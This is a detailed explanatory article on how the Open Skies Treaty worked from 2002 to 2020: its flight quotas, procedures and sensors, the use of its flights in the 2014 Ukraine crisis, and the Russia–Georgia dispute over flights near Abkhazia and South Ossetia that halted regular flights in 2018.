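# The Open Skies Treaty in practice, 2002 to 2020: observation flights, their uses and the compliance disputes

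## How observation flights were allotted and flown

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's entire territory and share the pictures. It had at most 34 members (states parties), whose territory stretched from Canada and the United States across Europe to Russia's Pacific coast. The treaty was meant to let governments that distrusted each other see where military forces were, and to get their officers used to working together.

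President Dwight Eisenhower first put the idea to the Soviet Union in July 1955, before either country had spy satellites. Moscow refused. Soviet leaders equated overflights with espionage and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), thought the United States had more to gain. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989 and widened it to all of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Hartwig Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, traces the revival to Bush's wish to test Mikhail Gorbachev's professed openness and to regain the initiative in arms control. (Spitzer, a physicist in Hamburg, followed the treaty from the start and sat in on its expert group on sensors.)

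Twenty-six states signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year had to ratify it first (Global Affairs Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002), so Russia could delay it for everyone. Russia ratified only in 2001. Its officers had feared espionage, and its parliament had been at odds with President Boris Yeltsin. Between signing and entry into force, the signatories made more than 400 trial flights by bilateral agreement. Eight more states joined by 2005: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Sweden, Slovenia, Croatia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

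### Quotas and the yearly distribution

Each state party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept over its territory each year, and an active quota, the number it may make over others. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one. Passive quotas roughly follow a country's size, but *Open Skies* (2012), by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna, also lists population and military, strategic and economic weight among the factors. The United States had a quota of 42. Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42 because they had formed a group that counted as a single party. Alexander Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* explains that a flight over either country or both used up one of the visitor's flights. Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine had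 12 each, Spain had four and Portugal had two.

A further rule stops one state from using up another's whole quota. Take half of the visitor's active quota and half of the host's passive quota, round each up, and the smaller number is the most flights the visitor may make over that host in a year:

limit = the smaller of ⌈A/2⌉ and ⌈P/2⌉

where A is the visitor's active quota and P the host's passive quota. For the United States over Russia and Belarus both halves are 21, so the limit is 21. Germany, with an active quota of 12, could make at most six flights there. Russia could make six over Germany, four over Norway (whose quota was seven) and two over Spain, the case the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) uses to illustrate the rule. So even if the United States had used its full allowance over Russia, half of Russia's quota would have remained for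 everyone else. Until the end of 2005 the numbers were lower still, since a state had to accept only 75 per cent of its passive quota, or 31 flights out of 42.

States may also share a flight. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021), a shared flight counts once against the active quota of every state that takes part, but only once against the host's passive quota. When Ukrainian observers joined a Canadian flight over Russia, for instance, Canada and Ukraine each used one active flight, and Russia had one fewer flight left to accept. Sharing saved money, and most states parties had no suitable aircraft, so they joined another state's flight or rented a plane. Germany paid about 50,000 euros a flight to rent Sweden's, not counting the salaries of its own team.

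The quotas set only the maximum number of flights, and the states parties negotiate each autumn who will fly over whom. According to Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, an informal working group chaired by Germany normally negotiates the distribution in early October. The Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), the body in Vienna where all states parties settle treaty questions, then adopts it. The OSCC decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision by objecting. Under the treaty, if three weeks of talks bring no agreement about a particular state, the previous year's distribution for that state stands. But the states parties treated the distribution as one package, so a single refusal could hold up all of it, and for this reason there were no regular flights in 2018.

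Once the distribution is settled, states may announce by 1 November how many flights they plan over each country in each quarter of the coming year. No country has to accept more than 16 planned flights in a quarter or host two observing teams at once. States whose dates clash consult each other and, if that fails, draw lots. Each visit can last up to 96 hours, counted to the end of the flight, so a full quota of 42 could occupy a host's escort teams for as many as 168 days a year.

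### One flight, step by step

When the observing party (the state making the flight) plans to bring its own aircraft, it notifies the observed party (the state being overflown) and, at the same time, all other states parties at least 72 hours before landing. The notice gives the place and time of arrival, the aircraft, the approximate length of the flight, and the name and passport number of everyone coming, but it does not have to give the route. The observed party must acknowledge the notice within 24 hours, and may at that point insist on supplying its own aircraft instead.

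The observing party has 96 hours from its scheduled arrival to complete the flight. The hosts first check the covers over the camera windows, which can be removed only from outside the aircraft so that the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. Up to ten inspectors may then spend up to eight hours checking that the plane's sensors match the certified ones and that nothing forbidden is on board. The treaty's annexes, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allow them to use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe for looking into cavities. The inspectors must finish at least four hours before take-off, and if they want more proof they can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a test target.

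The visitors submit a mission plan with the exact route and altitudes at an Open Skies airfield, which the hosts have designated for starting and ending flights. They may take off no sooner than 24 hours later. The hosts have four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, which they may do only because of dangerous weather, an unusable airfield, or a route that breaks the treaty's rules. No change may put any point of the territory off limits, even where the airspace is closed to ordinary traffic. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the plan was submitted, the visitors can cancel the flight without either side losing any quota.

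The aircraft may not circle over one spot, and it must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Its route must also stay within the maximum flight distance set for the airfield it starts from. In the 1992 text this was 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka near Moscow (later 5,500), 6,500 from Magadan in the Russian Far East, 4,900 from Washington Dulles and 1,200 from either of Germany's two airfields. A single flight over a country the size of Russia could therefore pass over any point the observing party chose, but it could cover only a small part of the territory. The dispute over Kaliningrad started when Russia later introduced a sublimit, a shorter maximum distance for one part of its territory.

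The day between the mission plan and take-off gives the hosts time to cover sensitive equipment. Spitzer counts this among the deliberate limits on what the treaty reveals. It makes the flights poorly suited to detecting movements that last a few hours. They are more useful for observing airfields, naval ports and missile sites, which nobody can hide overnight. Pictures from successive years show how these sites change.

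During the flight, the observed party has two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor for each station from which the crew controls a sensor. They may move about the aircraft, including the flight deck, listen to the radio, and record the altitude and how each camera is working. The crew may leave the planned route for reasons such as bad weather or a technical fault, but the observed party can forbid the use of sensors more than 50 kilometres from that route. Nobody may transmit the recorded data from the aircraft.

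After landing, both sides watch as the film is sealed in containers. Either side may develop it. The observed party must do so within three days, and the observing party within ten days of the aircraft's departure. The other side may send two officials to follow every step from the unsealing onwards. If there is a single negative, the observing party keeps the original and the observed party gets a first-generation duplicate. If the observing party's aircraft carried paired cameras and produced two negatives, the observed party chooses one and the observing party keeps the other, so the observing party has no reason to load one camera with worse film. Both sides sign a mission report, which every other state party receives within seven days. Any state party can then request copies of the pictures at its own expense.

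### What the sensors could and could not show

The treaty permits four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which the sensor can distinguish them. The limit is the same for still and video cameras.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still and video cameras | 30 cm | Tanks, artillery, aircraft, ships in port, buildings | Details such as a tank's antenna; anything beneath cloud or covers |
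| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | The shape of objects warmer or colder than their surroundings, by day or night | Objects at the same temperature as the ground around them |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Large objects and structures, in darkness and through cloud | The features that distinguish one vehicle from another |

The negotiators included infrared and radar sensors so that states could observe at any hour and in any weather. In practice, Graef notes, states used only the cameras and flew by day. Germany fitted a thermal camera to the aircraft it received in 2019, but could not have the camera certified until the OSCC agreed on a new procedure for that type of device.

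A camera's ground resolution depends on its height, so the treaty enforces the 30-centimetre limit by setting a minimum altitude for each camera. The certifying state flies the aircraft over a target of black and white bars in groups of different widths. Experts from the other states parties may attend, and together they identify the narrowest bars they can still tell apart in the picture. The width of one of these bars is the ground resolution. The camera's minimum altitude on observation flights is the height at which this width is 30 centimetres.

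The width of ground that one pixel of a digital camera covers is the pixel's own width multiplied by the camera's height above the ground and divided by the focal length of the lens. Germany's new cameras have pixels of 4.6 micrometres and lenses of up to 90 millimetres. At 5,870 metres, the planned height for the German high-altitude set, the longest lens gives 0.0000046 × 5,870 ÷ 0.09, or 0.30 metres, which is the treaty's limit. Flying lower with that lens would produce more detailed images than the treaty allows.

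A shorter lens reaches the same limit at a lower altitude. This helps because much of Europe is often overcast, and a flight can still succeed if its permitted altitude lies below the cloud. *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (Bell, Richter and Zagorski, 2020) makes this point when comparing the flights with satellites. But flying lower narrows the swath, the strip of ground the camera records as it passes. Russia's digital system covers a strip a little under three kilometres wide from about 1,100 metres, and about 12 kilometres wide from 6,500 metres or more.

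### From film to digital cameras

In 1992 commercial aerial cameras used film, mostly black and white, and the treaty allows only sensors that every state party can buy. Large digital cameras came on the market in 2000. The OSCC's members may update sensor types by consensus, so it could admit these cameras without sending the treaty back to parliaments, but it still needed years of tests. Its sensor group began intensive work in 2006, and in May 2010 the OSCC adopted rules for digital cameras that allow colour and near-infrared images as well as black and white.

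A digital file is easier to copy and alter than a negative, so the states parties had to agree on a new processing chain. The two sides seal the storage devices after the flight and open them together at the processing station. There they turn the raw data into finished images in an agreed format, make duplicates, and check that the duplicates match. Then they erase the raw data and verify the erasure. All states parties have access to documentation of the software. Because both governments end up with the same images and nothing more, Spitzer rates the images' authenticity above that of commercial satellite pictures, which a single company processes without outside checks.

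American officials had pressed for digital cameras since 2005, but Russia had the first system ready, an array of forty small cameras built from consumer parts, and presented it for certification in 2013. An aircraft may not make observation flights unless the states taking part in its certification agree on the report, and the United States withheld its signature for eight months. According to Spitzer, agencies in Washington suspected that the new camera would gather more than film did, but they lost to officials who argued that a resolution of 30 centimetres is the same in any medium. That argument seems right about resolution, but colour and digital files do make the pictures more useful, an advantage every state party could gain by going digital itself. Russia made its first digital observation flight in July 2014.

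A similar but shorter delay occurred in September 2018, when the American delegation took about two weeks longer than the others to approve Russia's new Tu-214 aircraft. Flights had already stopped on 1 January, eight months before the certification event, which doesn't fit the Congressional Research Service's explanation that an American hold on the cameras caused that year's missing flights. The United States ordered its own digital cameras in 2016 and in 2019 still expected to wait until autumn 2020 or spring 2021 for certification.

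### How many flights, and who flew over whom

Russia made the first flight under the treaty in August 2002, and the United States made its first in December. The states parties celebrated their 500th flight in 2008. The OSCE counted 836 by December 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Hits Milestone* reported the State Department's announcement of the 1,000th on 3 September 2013. The total reached 1,500 by early October 2019. Published totals differ mainly because they were written at different times, and the dated ones agree well with each other. The 500 flights after the 1,000th took six years, one of which had almost no flights, so a normal year had about 100.

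The states parties made some 100 flights in 2017, according to Spitzer. Russia used its whole quota of 42 over NATO countries, seven of them over the United States. The United States made 16 over Russia and Belarus. Ukraine made eight over other European states and Turkey, and took part in three shared flights over Russia. (Spitzer's 2019 paper gives Ukraine 12 in all, one more than these add up to.) Sweden made six and Finland two. Other NATO members made most of the remaining flights, mainly over Russia and Belarus, with a few over Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

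NATO members agreed, on the initiative of the US administration, not to fly over one another. By 2002 the détente of the early 1990s had faded, and the allies wanted to look at Russia and Belarus. A flight over a partner costs as much, and a government learns little from it that it could not learn by asking. The first distribution of flights, drawn up in 1992, had given Poland a flight over Germany, Hungary one over Romania, and Bulgaria one each over Greece, Italy and Turkey. As Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria joined NATO, the distribution stopped including such flights. Hungary and Romania even had to end a bilateral Open Skies agreement they had made in 1991.

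The agreement left more than two dozen governments competing for the same 42 places over Russia and Belarus, with little use for much of their active quota elsewhere. This is probably another reason why they shared flights so often. It also explains why the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, a comparison American officials liked to cite. Russia had as many flights to make, but spread them over almost the whole alliance.

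The states parties halted all flights in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and by 12 May the total was 1,517, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Group Statement* (2020), only about 17 more than the round figure for the previous October. Some flights resumed in August. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* describes a Russian flight over Germany on 10–13 August whose route included the American air base at Ramstein. Late in the year Russia stopped flying and imposed quarantine rules on foreign inspectors that made it practically impossible to keep to the treaty's timetable. The count for 2020 must therefore have fallen far short of the usual hundred.

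## What the pictures were used for: states without satellites and the Ukraine crisis of 2014

The governments that made these hundred or so flights a year had different aims, and Russia's neighbours mainly wanted the pictures. Spitzer lists the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Turkey and Ukraine as countries that had no reconnaissance satellites of their own and flew to see what Russian forces nearby were doing. The Baltic states used their yearly flight to observe the neighbouring Russian military district. Poland was most interested in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, where Russia keeps part of its Baltic fleet and short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads.

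Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took part in the treaty for the contact it brought between armed forces. They accepted flights over their own territory but made none of their own, though Belgian observers joined a Swedish flight in 2014. France, Germany, Italy and Britain had satellite pictures of Russia and Belarus and used the flights to supplement them. They also valued the flights as a way of dealing with the Russian military when relations were otherwise poor.

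The United States and Russia needed the pictures least. Both photographed missile and missile-defence sites that they already watched from space, and Russia also flew to demonstrate its presence across NATO. The American arms control expert Michael Krepon, whom Spitzer quotes, thought the treaty had "always been about symbolism rather than technical data collection", which describes the United States' interest in it better than Estonia's.

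Russian officials complained that the sharing of pictures favoured NATO. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies: Questions and Answers* (2020) argued that any NATO member flying over Russia could pass its pictures to its allies, while Russia had nobody to get pictures of NATO countries from, because the allies did not fly over one another. This is nearly right, except that Russia was entitled to buy copies of the pictures from Ukraine's flights over European states and Turkey. There were few of these flights compared with the allies' flights over Russia and Belarus.

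Governments also used the pictures to check on other arms control agreements. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed inspectors to visit military bases between the Atlantic and the Urals, and some governments used Open Skies pictures to prepare for these inspections. Russia stopped carrying out that treaty in December 2007, but states could still photograph its bases from the air. States also photographed sites where chemical weapons were stored or destroyed. Some of the trial flights of the 1990s had already provided information about Russian equipment that the army had moved east of the Urals, where the inspectors had no right to go.

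### What a flight cost, and whether satellites could replace it

By Spitzer's figures, Germany paid about 50,000 euros to rent Sweden's aircraft for a flight that could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 euros a site. A high-resolution satellite picture ordered at short notice could cost up to several thousand dollars. At 3,000 dollars each, separate pictures of the same sites would cost 90,000 to 150,000 dollars.

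The comparison makes the flight look somewhat cheaper relative to satellite pictures than it was. It leaves out the German team's pay, uses a price near the top of the range for satellite pictures, and ignores that one picture may cover two neighbouring sites. It also depends on the aircraft being rented. Germany's own new aircraft cost about 120 million euros, including crew training. If Germany used it for 12 flights a year over 20 years, the purchase alone would cost 500,000 euros a flight, less whatever other states paid to lease it. The flights were therefore cheap mainly for states that rented or shared an aircraft.

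For many members, including NATO allies, the flights were the only way to take pictures from above without depending on anyone else's satellites. The best commercial satellites match the treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimetres, and American spy satellites are better still, but Bell and colleagues call the idea that the United States could simply give other countries the pictures "equal parts arrogant and ill-informed". A government on its own flight could choose the route instead of relying on what Washington chose to photograph and release.

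Aircraft can fly below cloud, which gives them a real advantage over satellites in northern Europe. Bell and colleagues also think it is easier to plan a flight within 24 hours than to redirect a satellite, but this argument is weaker. The treaty requires 72 hours' notice and another day's wait after the observing state submits its mission plan, so the aircraft takes off at least four days after the state announces the visit, which is slow in a fast-moving crisis.

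The last argument is that governments can share Open Skies pictures. Secrecy rules often prevent a state from showing its satellite pictures to others, but Open Skies pictures are unclassified. The observed state also helps to make them, so Bell and colleagues call them "tamper-proof".

The pictures are unclassified, but Spitzer notes that they remain confidential among the states parties, so even the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre has no access to them. When NATO wanted the public to see Russian artillery near Ukraine in spring 2014, it released a commercial satellite picture. *Ukraine Crisis Has Triggered Unprecedented Spying From the Sky* (Koren, 2014) reproduces it.

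### March 2014: flights over Ukraine and over Russia

After Russia seized and annexed Crimea in March 2014, Ukraine feared that Russian troops would go further. Governments first turned to the Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 OSCE states that allows inspections on the ground. But Russia had to accept only three inspections and two evaluation visits a year. According to Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis*, other states had already used two of the inspections and both visits on earlier Russian exercises, mostly far from Ukraine. Ukraine used the last inspection in the border regions of Belgorod and Kursk. Open Skies provided many more chances to observe, with a quota of 42 flights a year over Russia and Belarus.

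The treaty also allows extraordinary flights, which are flights outside the quotas that the observing and observed states agree between themselves. Koren traces this provision to the break-up of Yugoslavia, which was under way when diplomats were negotiating the treaty. No state had used it in the treaty's first 12 years. In March 2014 Ukraine asked for two such flights over its own territory, to find out whether Russian forces had moved beyond Crimea. Friedt (2014), in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Negotiations*, described them to Congress as the State Department's acting head of arms control. Her account and the one from Brookings together give this sequence:

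| Date | Flown over | Observing states | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Ukraine, from Kyiv south to Odessa | Sweden, with Norway, Belgium and Britain | Extraordinary |
| 14 March | Ukraine, along its eastern border | United States, with Canada and Estonia | Extraordinary |
| 19 March | Ukraine | Romania | Within quota |
| 20 March | Russia, near the border | Ukraine | Extraordinary |
| 20 or 24 March | Russia, near the border | Germany and the United States | Within quota |

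Brookings dates the German-American flight to 20 March, while Friedt dates it to 24 March. A visit can last four days, so Brookings may have given the date it began and Friedt the date it ended.

Friedt told Congress that the flights over Ukraine had reassured the Ukrainians. The flights also gave seven other governments their own pictures, so they did not have to rely on Ukraine's word. Only the flights over Russia could show what was gathering on the Russian side of the border. Russia did not have to accept the Ukrainian flight of 20 March, which fell outside the quotas, but it let Ukraine photograph the border area in the same month that it annexed Crimea.

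### April 2014: pictures in Vienna and a refused flight

On 28 March the United States asked Russia to explain the purpose, strength and composition of its forces near Ukraine, which units they belonged to and how long they would stay. The American ambassador raised these questions again at a special OSCE meeting on 7 April. In his statement, *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine* (Baer 2014), he described a substantial force in the Rostov and Belgorod regions and near Klimovo, about 20 kilometres from the border, with aircraft ready to support it. He said the force appeared designed to intimidate Ukraine or to invade at short notice, and he called on Russia to offer extra Open Skies flights. The American delegation showed Open Skies pictures of the forces at this meeting and at another on 17 April. Russia refused to take part in the consultations.

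Between these two meetings, a dispute broke out over an American flight planned for 14 to 16 April. Fox News' *Russia blocks US from treaty approved spy flights* reported that Russia had cancelled it 72 hours in advance to stop the United States from watching its troops. This would have been a serious breach if true, but both governments later gave a different account.

Interfax's *Defense Ministry says U.S.-Czech Open Skies mission denial lawful* (2014) gives Russia's account, from Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov. The United States and the Czech Republic gave notice on 10 April that they would land at Kubinka, near Moscow, on 14 April. When they did not arrive, Russia agreed to a 24-hour delay. They missed that deadline too and asked for another day, which Russia refused. Antonov cited the treaty's rule that a host may turn away an aircraft more than 24 hours late. In TASS's *US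 stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive* (2014), a Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman added that waiting for the plane had already cost Russia money.

A State Department official confirmed the main facts to the Washington Free Beacon. *U.S. Conducts Spy Flight Over Russia* (2014), the paper's article, reports that bad weather had delayed the aircraft beyond the permitted time, which allowed Russia to cancel the flight. It also quotes an unnamed American official who suspected that Moscow wanted to hide its troops. Russia may well have welcomed the excuse, but it had the right to refuse, and its refusal delayed the flight by only a week.

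A Czech and American team began its flight on 21 April. Casey and Holecek (2014), in *Czech and American soldiers monitor the Russia-Ukraine border*, report that the team changed its route to follow the border because of the crisis, and that Russia accepted the plan. With six Russians on board, the plane made two trips of about six hours from Kubinka, covering some 5,000 kilometres in total. Its crew photographed bases, storage areas, nuclear power stations and dams from no lower than three kilometres. The Russians and the Czechs each got copies of the photographs.

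### How many flights, and the loss of the border

Friedt told Congress that by 29 April the United States and 15 other states had flown a total of 11 missions over Ukraine and western Russia. That week an American crew was in Kyiv for another extraordinary flight over eastern Ukraine. Koren reports five, but Friedt's testimony mentions only one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Survives Tension* counts three American flights over Ukraine among the 17 that the United States had made so far that year. It says they covered Crimea as well as the east, which is probably wrong, since Spitzer reports that other states stopped flying over Crimea after the annexation.

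Spitzer counts some twenty flights by Western states on the Russian side of the border between April and July. The Russian Foreign Ministry counts 19 for the summer. These are very likely the same flights, and they let Western teams photograph the area more than once a week.

The flights near the border ended after a missile brought down the Malaysian airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July. Eleven months later, Gottemoeller (2015), then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe in a Changing European Security Environment* that the United States had since been unable to fly near the border in either country. She did not say who had prevented it. The danger alone might explain it, because Open Skies aircraft are unarmed and keep to a route that the hosts know in advance. Spitzer treats war zones as closed to them.

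Inspection on the ground was dangerous too. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *U.S.–Russia Nuclear Arms Negotiations* (2014), the transcript of the hearing at which Friedt spoke, records that pro-Russian separatists had abducted a German-led Vienna Document team in Slovyansk the week before the hearing. Until July, the flights let governments observe the border without sending people into the towns where there was fighting. After that, governments could use the flights to observe Russian bases farther away, but not the places where troops and weapons might cross.

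### One set of pictures, two readings

Friedt said the German-American flight had helped to "substantiate Russian military activity in Belgorod, Boguchar, and Rostov", which Russia denied. The Russian Foreign Ministry wrote in 2020 that the 19 flights had "convincingly proved" that there had been no build-up on the border. Neither government suggested in these statements that anyone had altered the pictures.

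Friedt was talking about March, and the ministry about the summer. Some troops may have left in between, and Baer mentioned a Russian report in early April that one battalion was withdrawing. But a withdrawal doesn't reconcile the two accounts, because Antonov was already disputing in the spring that Russia had thousands of troops near the border, while American officials put the number at about 40,000.

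Bell and colleagues write that a state "cannot deny the validity" of pictures it helped to make, and that a flight can provide "undeniable" confirmation of a deployment. Joint production does make it hard to call a picture a fake, but it does much less to settle what the picture shows. A photograph could answer only one of the questions that the United States put to Russia on 28 March, the one about strength and composition, and only in part. Analysts can count the tanks and guns in a field, but they cannot tell from a picture why the tanks are there, how long they will stay or, usually, which unit they belong to.

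A build-up is also difficult to show because it is a change, so a government needs earlier pictures of the same places and an agreed idea of what is normal there. Part of Baer's argument that this was not an exercise was that Russia was keeping a large force in the field at the time of year when conscripts normally go home, which no camera could record. Russia and the United States also disagreed about whether the forces reached the Vienna Document's threshold for notice, which is 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

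The day's warning before each flight makes a picture of an empty field weaker evidence than a picture of tanks. A hundred tanks in a picture were there whether or not their commander knew the plane was coming, but an empty field may mean only that the tanks left the day before or were hidden under trees or covers. A force of 40,000 is hard to hide in a day, so the flights were well suited to detecting a large build-up, and repeated flights that found nothing would be some evidence against one. But proving that no build-up happened takes much more evidence than proving that one did, and the ministry offered no vehicle counts or comparisons with earlier pictures. For the spring, at least, the American reading is better supported, and the commercial picture of Russian artillery that NATO released is further evidence for it.

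Even perfect pictures of the border would not have shown much of what the Americans were complaining about by late April. State Department officials said that Russian special services were directing the building seizures and roadblocks in eastern Ukraine. A photograph taken from three kilometres does not show small groups of men without heavy weapons, or at least does not identify them as Russian soldiers.

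### Ukraine's later flights, and December 2018

Before 2014 Ukraine had not flown over Russia. From 2015 it did so regularly as a partner on flights led by other states, including one each by the United States, Canada and Sweden in 2017. Ukrainian officers travelled to Russian airfields and flew with Russian monitors while Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas. Their government received its own copies of pictures that it could not have taken from space.

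The next extraordinary flight, on 6 December 2018, was the only flight made under the treaty that year. Quota flights were halted, but an extraordinary flight needed only the consent of the country overflown. In late November Russian forces had attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea with the Sea of Azov, and Ukraine said that Russia was also reinforcing its troops near the border. *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (Reif, 2019) reports that Ukraine requested the flight and that an American aircraft flew over eastern Ukraine with observers from the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Romania, Britain and Ukraine.

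The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Flight Over Ukraine* says the timing was meant "to reaffirm U.S. commitment to Ukraine and other partner nations". It condemns the attack at sea but does not mention anything the crew hoped to photograph. Defense News understood the flight as a message and titled its 2018 report *In warning to Russia, US flies Open Skies aircraft over Ukrainian territory*. The plane flew over Ukraine, not Russia, and Ukraine had its own Open Skies aircraft that could photograph its territory. But Ukraine could not by itself supply an American plane with officers from five other NATO countries on board, less than two weeks after the clash.

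## Flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and the halt of 2018

In 2010, Russia had already closed a much smaller stretch of its border, in the Caucasus, to observation flights. The dispute over this strip eventually stopped regular flights by every state party for a year.

The dispute began with the one exception to the rule that an observing state may fly anywhere. Under Article VI, Section II, paragraph 2 of the treaty, the flight path must not come within ten kilometres of "the border with an adjacent State that is not a State Party". This restriction protects countries that never agreed to be photographed, and nobody objects to it along Russia's borders with Kazakhstan or China. It did not apply to Russia's border with Georgia, because Georgia ratified the treaty in 1998. Georgia's internationally recognised territory includes Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions on the Russian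 border that broke away in wars in the early 1990s.

In August 2008, after a short war with Georgia, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The treaty allows aircraft over Russia to fly right up to the border with Georgia, which is a party, but requires them to stay ten kilometres from neighbouring states outside the treaty. On Russia's reading, aircraft therefore had to avoid a ten-kilometre strip of Russian territory along its borders with the two regions. A government that agreed to avoid the strip would be treating the regions as states. By 2018 only Venezuela, Nicaragua, Nauru and Syria had joined Russia in recognising them, and none of the four belonged to the treaty. Graef (2020) reports in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* that no other state party shared Russia's reading.

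### From a refused flight plan to a closed country

Russia and Georgia kept cooperating for a while after the war. In October 2009 they flew over each other's territory with Britain as a partner. Then, in May 2010, Russia rejected the plan for an American and Romanian flight over southern Russia because the route came within ten kilometres of Abkhazia. Mariam Grigalashvili, an analyst at the Georgian Institute of Politics, writes in *Treaty on Open Skies: Could International Observation Flights be Canceled?* (2018) that Russia never publicly explained why it had waited almost two years to object. The reason may simply be that no earlier route had gone so close.

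Georgia kept accepting Russian flights for more than a year after the refusal. A Georgian defence ministry list that Grigalashvili reproduces shows seven flights with Russian participation since 2003, the last a joint flight with Britain in September 2011. Spitzer describes one such flight a year from 2004 to 2011, but the list has none in 2008 or 2010. On 17 October 2011 Russia told the OSCC that it would keep refusing flights in the strip.

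Georgia's ambassador replied in a letter of 4 April 2012 that Georgia would no longer allow any flight with Russian participation over its territory and would make no flights over Russia. The Georgian Foreign Ministry added that it would continue to implement the treaty with all other members, according to Civil Georgia's *Georgia Ceases Open Skies Treaty Vis-à-Vis Russia* (2012).

### The two legal cases

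The Georgian ministry argued that Russia could not "unilaterally alter the geographical coverage of the multilateral Treaty" by recognising a new entity on another member's territory. Grigalashvili stresses in *The Treaty on Open Skies and the Causes of Russian-Georgian Confrontation* (2018) that Georgia had joined within its recognised borders. The argument is strong, because if one member's recognition were enough to create a non-member, any government could close part of its own border to observation flights by recognising a separatist region next door.

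The Russian Foreign Ministry maintained that Russia "had to comply" with the ten-kilometre rule because it had recognised the regions. But in 2018 Russia offered to stop applying the rule if Georgia accepted Russian flights. The rule exists to protect the neighbour, so it is odd for Russia to treat it as binding and also offer to trade it for its own benefit.

Russia's better argument was against Georgia's response, which was to close its whole territory, some 70,000 square kilometres, to Russian flights, even though Article III obliges every member to accept flights. The strip makes up 0.02 per cent of Russian territory by the ministry's figures, or about 3,400 square kilometres, equivalent to a band ten kilometres wide and 340 long.

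Grigalashvili defends the Georgian decision under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention allows a state that is specially affected by a material breach to suspend a treaty in its relations with the state responsible. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Richter (2020) notes in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* that Georgia alone called the Russian restriction a material breach, although its NATO supporters agreed that Russia was wrong.

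They were probably right to stop there. The restriction hardly affected observation, which is the treaty's purpose, although Georgia could say it harmed the country's claim to its own borders. So although Russia was very likely wrong about the strip, Georgia's response is hard to justify in law.

### What the strip cost in pictures

The rule limits only where the aircraft may fly, and the treaty lets its cameras cover ground up to 50 kilometres to each side of the route. According to Graef, the panoramic cameras on American aircraft record a swath more than 20 kilometres wide if the aircraft flies high enough and the weather is good. Such an aircraft, flying along the edge of the strip, would therefore photograph a little over ten kilometres to each side, just enough to reach the border. A camera with a 12-kilometre swath, like Russia's digital system at high altitude, would miss the last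 four kilometres before the border.

The Russian ministry wrote that the right cameras could "reliably" photograph the strip from outside it. "Reliably" is too strong, because much of the border runs along the main ridge of the Caucasus, where a slope can hide a valley from a camera pointed sideways.

The strip also matters more than its size suggests, since any troops driving from Russia into either region have to cross it. But the loss of coverage was small, because those troops must first cross the ground behind the strip. That ground remained open to every observing state except Georgia, which had given up its flights over Russia.

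### The bid of October 2017 and the year without flights

After 2012 Russia could still request a flight over Georgia in the yearly distribution. The United States and its allies avoided a confrontation by claiming all the available flights over Georgia first, as Bell and colleagues describe. There were only four to claim, according to Graef's *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The observing states did not always use all four, and the Georgian list shows four flights in 2013 but three a year from 2015 to 2017.

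*Open Skies: A Status Neutral Approach for Georgia and Russia* (Frear, 2017) records that Russia still made requests in 2015 and 2016, and withdrew the second after Georgia vetoed it. In October 2017 Russia bid successfully for one of the places and did not withdraw. Georgia then refused to approve the distribution of flights for all 34 states. The United States, Britain and Canada supported Georgia's position on the two regions.

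Accounts differ on why this happened in 2017. *Open Skies Treaty: A Quiet Legacy Under Threat* (Bell and Wier, 2019) blames "apparent neglect" by the United States and its partners, which had failed to coordinate as in earlier years. Richter writes that Moscow was no longer willing to accept Georgia's ban. Both explanations are probably true. The lack of coordination left a place free, but Russia had dropped its request a year earlier when faced with a Georgian veto and could have done so again.

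No state made a regular flight in 2018. Crews stayed in practice with training flights, and the only observation flight was the extraordinary one over Ukraine in December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports that the committee chairman, Bob Corker, said at a Senate hearing in September that the United States could live without the data, but that "it hurts the 32 other countries" without the same alternatives. Some of the 32 also had satellites, but his point held for countries such as Estonia and Ukraine.

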